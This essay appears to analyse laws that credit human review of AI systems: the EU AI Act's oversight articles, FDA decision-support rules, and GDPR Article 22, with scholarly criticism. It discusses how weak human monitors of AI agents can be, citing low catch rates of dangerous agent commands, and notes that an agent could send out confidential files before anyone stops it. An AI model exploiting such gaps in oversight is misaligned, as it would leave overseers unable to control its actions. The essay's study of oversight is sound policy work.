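Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The engineer Anthropic quotes keeps three or four sessions open at once and uses automated checks for all his programming, but he looks at each action when Claude reviews another person's code for him. These code reviews produce far fewer requests than ordinary programming, and the person overseeing them has a personal reason to read the requests. The seeded test of 1,053 testers did not measure this kind of human review, so a company that wants credit for it would have to run its own test.

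## Laws that rely on human review of AI

A company that wants credit for its reviewers in a safety analysis has to test them. Several laws give similar credit without requiring a test, by permitting an AI system or regulating it less strictly because a person is involved. Lawmakers do not put a number on this credit, but like the credit for the operator at the fuel depot, it means the system needs less protection of other kinds.

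The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems in sensitive areas such as hiring, credit and policing as "high-risk", which brings extra duties. Article 6(3) exempts systems in these areas that pose no significant risk, for instance because they do not materially influence decisions. A system can qualify if it looks for unusual patterns in decisions that people have already made and is not meant to replace or influence those decisions without proper human review. For example, a program that checks whether a teacher's grades depart from the teacher's usual pattern could qualify.

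The *provider*, usually the company that developed the system, makes this assessment itself. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, still requires the provider to document the assessment and register the system, but reduces the information it must register.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14(1) of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use (European Commission, *Article 14*). The article does not specify how effective the oversight must be.

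The second paragraph sets the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. The overseer is therefore often the last barrier. The third paragraph requires measures that suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider may build these measures into the system, where technically feasible, or specify them for the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system.

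The fourth paragraph lists what the provider must enable overseers to do. The list fits the division of a human barrier into detection, diagnosis and action quite well:

| Clause | What the overseer must be able to do | Part of the barrier |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand what the system can and cannot do, monitor it and notice anomalies | Detection |
| (b) | Remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output | Detection and diagnosis |
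| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Diagnosis |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Action |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system so that it comes to a halt in a safe state | Action |

Clause (e) works best for machines that have a safe state, such as a robot arm that can stop moving. Stopping an AI agent does not bring back confidential files it has already sent to a stranger.

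All five abilities apply only "as appropriate and proportionate", and none includes a time requirement. Article 26 adds that deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A reviewer with 14 seconds for each request could have a clear manual, a stop button and full authority to use it, and still be unable to review requests properly. A court could reasonably conclude that such oversight is not "effective", but deployers have no minimum review time to use when planning their staffing.

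### A psychological term in a statute

Clause (b) names automation bias, which is unusual for a law. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the consequences. The clause requires the provider to enable overseers to be aware of the bias, but it does not require anyone to show that overseers resist it.

Awareness is weak protection. The students in Skitka's flight simulator knew that their aid could fail, yet they followed most of its wrong instructions. The clause is also hard to enforce, because an authority would have to establish what a reviewer was aware of at the time. A provider could point to a warning in the manual, and the reviewer could truthfully say they had read it.

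Laux and Ruschemeier criticise the Act for concentrating on providers, because this does not adequately address the design and working context that cause the bias. A provider can place the evidence next to the recommendation on the screen, but the deployer decides how many cases each reviewer gets and whether overruling the system will count against them. They propose that technical standards should refer to the state of research, which would be an improvement because research results change faster than statutes. The clause still has some value as it stands, because a provider can no longer say that nobody could have foreseen the problem.

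The 2026 amendments weakened a related duty. The Act had required providers and deployers of all AI systems, not only high-risk ones, to ensure that their staff understood AI sufficiently well. They now have to take measures to support this understanding, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. The separate duty to choose competent, trained overseers for high-risk systems remains.

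### Two people for a face match

The strictest rule in Article 14 covers *remote biometric identification*, such as finding a person in a crowd by comparing faces with a database. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

The European Commission's *Scope and objectives*, a set of questions and answers on the Act, warns that even an error rate of 0.1% matters when a system scans large numbers of people, for example at a train station. With 100,000 travellers a day, it would mean 100 wrong matches. Suppose that a checker working alone would accept 20% of these. If two checkers were fully independent, both would accept 4 of the 100:

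100 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 4

But both look at the same two photographs, and both know that the computer has found a match. If their dependence is high, the formula from the handbook by Swain and Guttmann gives the second checker a 60% chance of accepting a match that the first has wrongly accepted:

100 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 12

The second checker is still useful, because one person alone would have let 20 wrong matches through. The word "separately" should at least prevent the second checker from countersigning the first one's verdict, but both can still make the same mistake if the photograph is misleading.

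The rule also has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where it does not apply if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Agencies in these fields can arrest people or turn them away at a border, so the exception can remove the second check where a wrong match does the most harm.

### When Article 14 will apply

None of this is binding yet. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Days before that date, an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives two dates:

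- 2 December 2027 for systems in the sensitive areas listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit and policing
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices

Many older systems will be exempt for longer. A provider that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the relevant date may keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. An employer could therefore buy a hiring system in 2028 that the Act does not require to allow human oversight, because another customer bought the same model in 2027. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

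The amendments also removed machinery from the direct scope of Article 14. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

Lawmakers justified the delay mainly by the lack of technical standards and of national authorities to enforce the rules. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards in May 2023, but they missed the August 2025 deadline. To speed up the work, the two bodies decided to let a draft skip the final vote if it does well in the public consultation. Comments from the consultation then go into the next version (CEN and CENELEC, 2025). This saves time, but companies may have to follow a first edition with known but uncorrected faults.

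The first standard written for the Act came out in July 2026. According to CEN and CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), it covers quality management, meaning how a provider organises and documents its work. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists 35 standards from the responsible committee as still under development.

The draft standard on human oversight reached public consultation in August 2026, and comments closed on 7 October. The contents list of its German edition, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), is much closer to safety engineering than Article 14 is. It divides oversight into retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. It includes clauses on how quickly a person must react, on overload, on cases where a person technically cannot intervene in real time, and on the independence of people who check face matches. Another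 clause covers testing for automation bias, which goes beyond the awareness that the Act requires.

Standards are voluntary, but a provider that follows one listed in the EU's Official Journal benefits from a *presumption of conformity*, which means authorities assume it has met the corresponding requirements. The Commission can list a standard if it finds that the standard accurately reflects the Act. Publication by CEN and CENELEC alone does not create the presumption, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. If the final oversight standard lets a provider pass the bias test without reaching any particular result, listing it would give providers legal protection based on a weak test.

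### Medical advice that a doctor can check

US law gives a larger credit, because human review can take software out of medical device regulation altogether. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some *clinical decision support*, software that helps health professionals decide on prevention, diagnosis or treatment. To qualify, the software must meet four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic devices.
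2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or treatment guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional.
4. It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on it.

Under the first criterion, software that finds polyps or analyzes mammograms stays regulated, however carefully a doctor checks its results. A program that compares a patient's prescriptions with published drug interactions can be exempt, because a doctor can look up the interactions.

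The fourth criterion concerns what the developer intends and makes possible, not whether professionals actually review the basis or how many errors they find. In the experiment by Chanda and colleagues, doctors could read the AI system's sources, which is close to the situation the criterion describes, but they still answered wrongly in most of the cases where the system was wrong.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, interpreted the criteria strictly in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022). The FDA said that automation bias is worse when software presents a single answer instead of a list of options, and when a professional has to act at once and has no time to consider other information. It therefore treated software for time-critical decisions, such as sepsis or stroke alarms, as a device.

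Nuclear regulators use the same reasoning when they refuse to count on operators in the first half hour. The FDA did not set a minimum number of minutes, though, so each developer has to judge whether a decision is urgent.

For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommended that developers explain in plain language how the software reaches its recommendations, what data they used to develop it and how well it performed in studies. It also recommended that the software show relevant gaps, such as missing patient data. These recommendations are close to the engineering condition that a person must have the information needed for a diagnosis.

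In January 2026 the FDA said it no longer intends to enforce the device requirements against software that gives only one recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Urgent decisions remain a reason to regulate the software, because a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the recommendation.

The change is reasonable where medical guidelines leave only one option, because listing bad alternatives would not help anyone. But it also removes a protection that the FDA had justified four years earlier by citing automation bias. A doctor who sees a single recommendation has nothing on the screen to compare it with, and the software may wrongly treat the case as having only one right answer.

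### When a decision is "solely" automated

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, credits human involvement differently. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, state their view and contest the decision.

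Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that are solely automated, so a company can avoid it by giving a person real influence over the decision. *Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling* (2018), from the European data protection authorities, states that a company cannot avoid the article by fabricating human involvement. An employee who routinely applies the machine's result without any real influence on it does not count. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

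Courts have applied similar tests. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on the cases of drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated on suspicion of fraud. Uber argued that its employees had reviewed the cases. The court held that Uber had not shown this review to be much more than a symbolic act, partly because the company had not made clear what qualifications and knowledge the reviewers had. An engineer would similarly give no credit to an operator whose training nobody had documented.

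The Court of Justice of the European Union went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated the score and the bank made the decision. But according to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. The Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

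The ruling makes it harder for a company to pass off an automated decision as a human one by having someone sign it. But a court still cannot tell from a high rate of agreement whether loan officers read the files, and the same is true of developers who approve an agent's requests. The court has to look at which scores the loan officers overrule, and neither Article 22 nor the guidelines require a company to collect that information.

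### Ben Green's objection

The strongest criticism of these laws is that they rely on oversight people cannot provide. Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, surveyed 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Some restricted fully automated decisions, some stressed that officials may depart from an algorithm's advice, and some required human involvement to be meaningful.

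Green first argues, on empirical grounds, that people defer to algorithms, overrule them in the wrong cases, and usually cannot judge how good a particular piece of advice is. Policies that call for "meaningful" involvement do not change this, because nobody has shown how to achieve it. Green's second argument is political. The policies promise a safeguard that does not work, which makes faulty and controversial algorithms look acceptable and lets agencies and developers shift the blame for errors to the official at the end of the process.

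He proposes to reverse the burden of proof. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all, and provide evidence that the people overseeing it can do what the agency expects of them. The public could then review and reject the proposal before the agency adopts the system. The demand for evidence closely resembles the validation test for an independent protection layer.

Whether oversight rules do harm depends largely on what would happen without them. Suppose an agency's system makes 50 serious errors a year and reviewers catch 14% of them, about the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers caught. If the agency would have used the system anyway, the reviewers prevent 7 errors. If lawmakers allowed the system only because of the promised review, the rule has helped to cause the other 43. Even then, the agency should compare the 43 with the number of errors its staff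 made each year before it had the system, which may have been higher.

The argument's first step is also too broad if it means that people can never oversee machines. Experience helped radiologists resist wrong suggestions, and a reviewer with separate information can catch errors that the machine cannot. The evidence supports Green's demand for proof in each case better than it supports a general claim that oversight fails.

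Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) argue in *Humans in the Loop* that, besides catching errors, a human may be there to explain a decision, to treat the person affected with dignity or to bear responsibility. They want lawmakers to specify the human's role and create the conditions for it. A social worker who tells a family why it has lost a benefit may be doing something valuable even without ever finding a mistake. But a law that involves people for these other reasons should not accept a less accurate system because they are there.

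### Contesting decisions and assigning responsibility

Some legal scholars put more trust in the people affected by a decision. In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), Kaminski and Urban argue for a right to challenge significant decisions made by AI systems. Someone wrongly refused a loan may know that the lender has confused them with a neighbour of the same name. That knowledge comes from outside the system, so a complaint can be more independent than a routine review.

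People can use the right only if they learn enough about the decision. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled on the case of an Austrian woman who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. It held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied in a way she can understand, and that a complex formula is not enough. The AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation when the output of a high-risk system leads to a decision with legal effects.

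The right to contest a decision is limited as a safety barrier by how many people use it. If 20% of people wrongly refused a loan complain, and the lender corrects 70% of those cases, the right fixes 14% of wrongful refusals. It does not catch loans the lender should have refused, because successful applicants will not complain. It also applies only after the decision, which may be acceptable for a loan but not for surgery. Contestation therefore works better as an addition to other safeguards, and companies can learn from complaints which errors their reviewers miss.

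Clear responsibility could also help by giving the company that chose the system and set the workload a reason to find out whether its reviewers are effective. But the reviewer may end up with the responsibility instead. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Her 2019 paper of that name describes how people with little control over an automated system take the blame when it fails.

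The crash in Tempe fits her description. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation. She was at fault for not watching the road, but punishing her did nothing to correct the company decisions that had made her the only barrier.

### The rules against the engineering conditions

A process engineer would ask whether each law gives the reviewer enough time, information and authority, whether it makes the review independent, and whether it requires anyone to measure the result:

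| Rule | Time | Information | Authority | Independence | Measured catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Not mentioned | Required | Required | Only awareness of automation bias | No |
| AI Act, two-person rule | Not mentioned | As above | Required | Two separate checks | No |
| US decision support exemption, as the FDA reads it | Urgent decisions excluded | Basis of the advice | Professional decides | Professional can review the basis | No |
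| GDPR Article 22, as regulators read it | Not mentioned | All relevant data | Required | Real influence on the result | No |

Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and probability thresholds they have defined in advance. A provider might therefore have to show that its system wrongly rejects no more than 2% of qualified job applicants, but nobody has to show how many of those rejections the human overseer reverses.

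The laws may cover too many kinds of work for a single required catch rate. A reviewer of job applications and a doctor face different errors with different consequences. A law could instead let the provider or deployer set the number, as Article 9 does for the machine, and require them to publish the target and test reviewers against it with seeded errors. Small organisations might struggle to afford enough tests. They could pool results from similar workplaces, though this would have the same drawback as pooling alarm drills.

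After the 737 MAX crashes, the US Congress demanded evidence for pilots' response times. A similar clause for AI would require a company that relies on human reviewers to provide evidence of how often those reviewers catch the system's errors.
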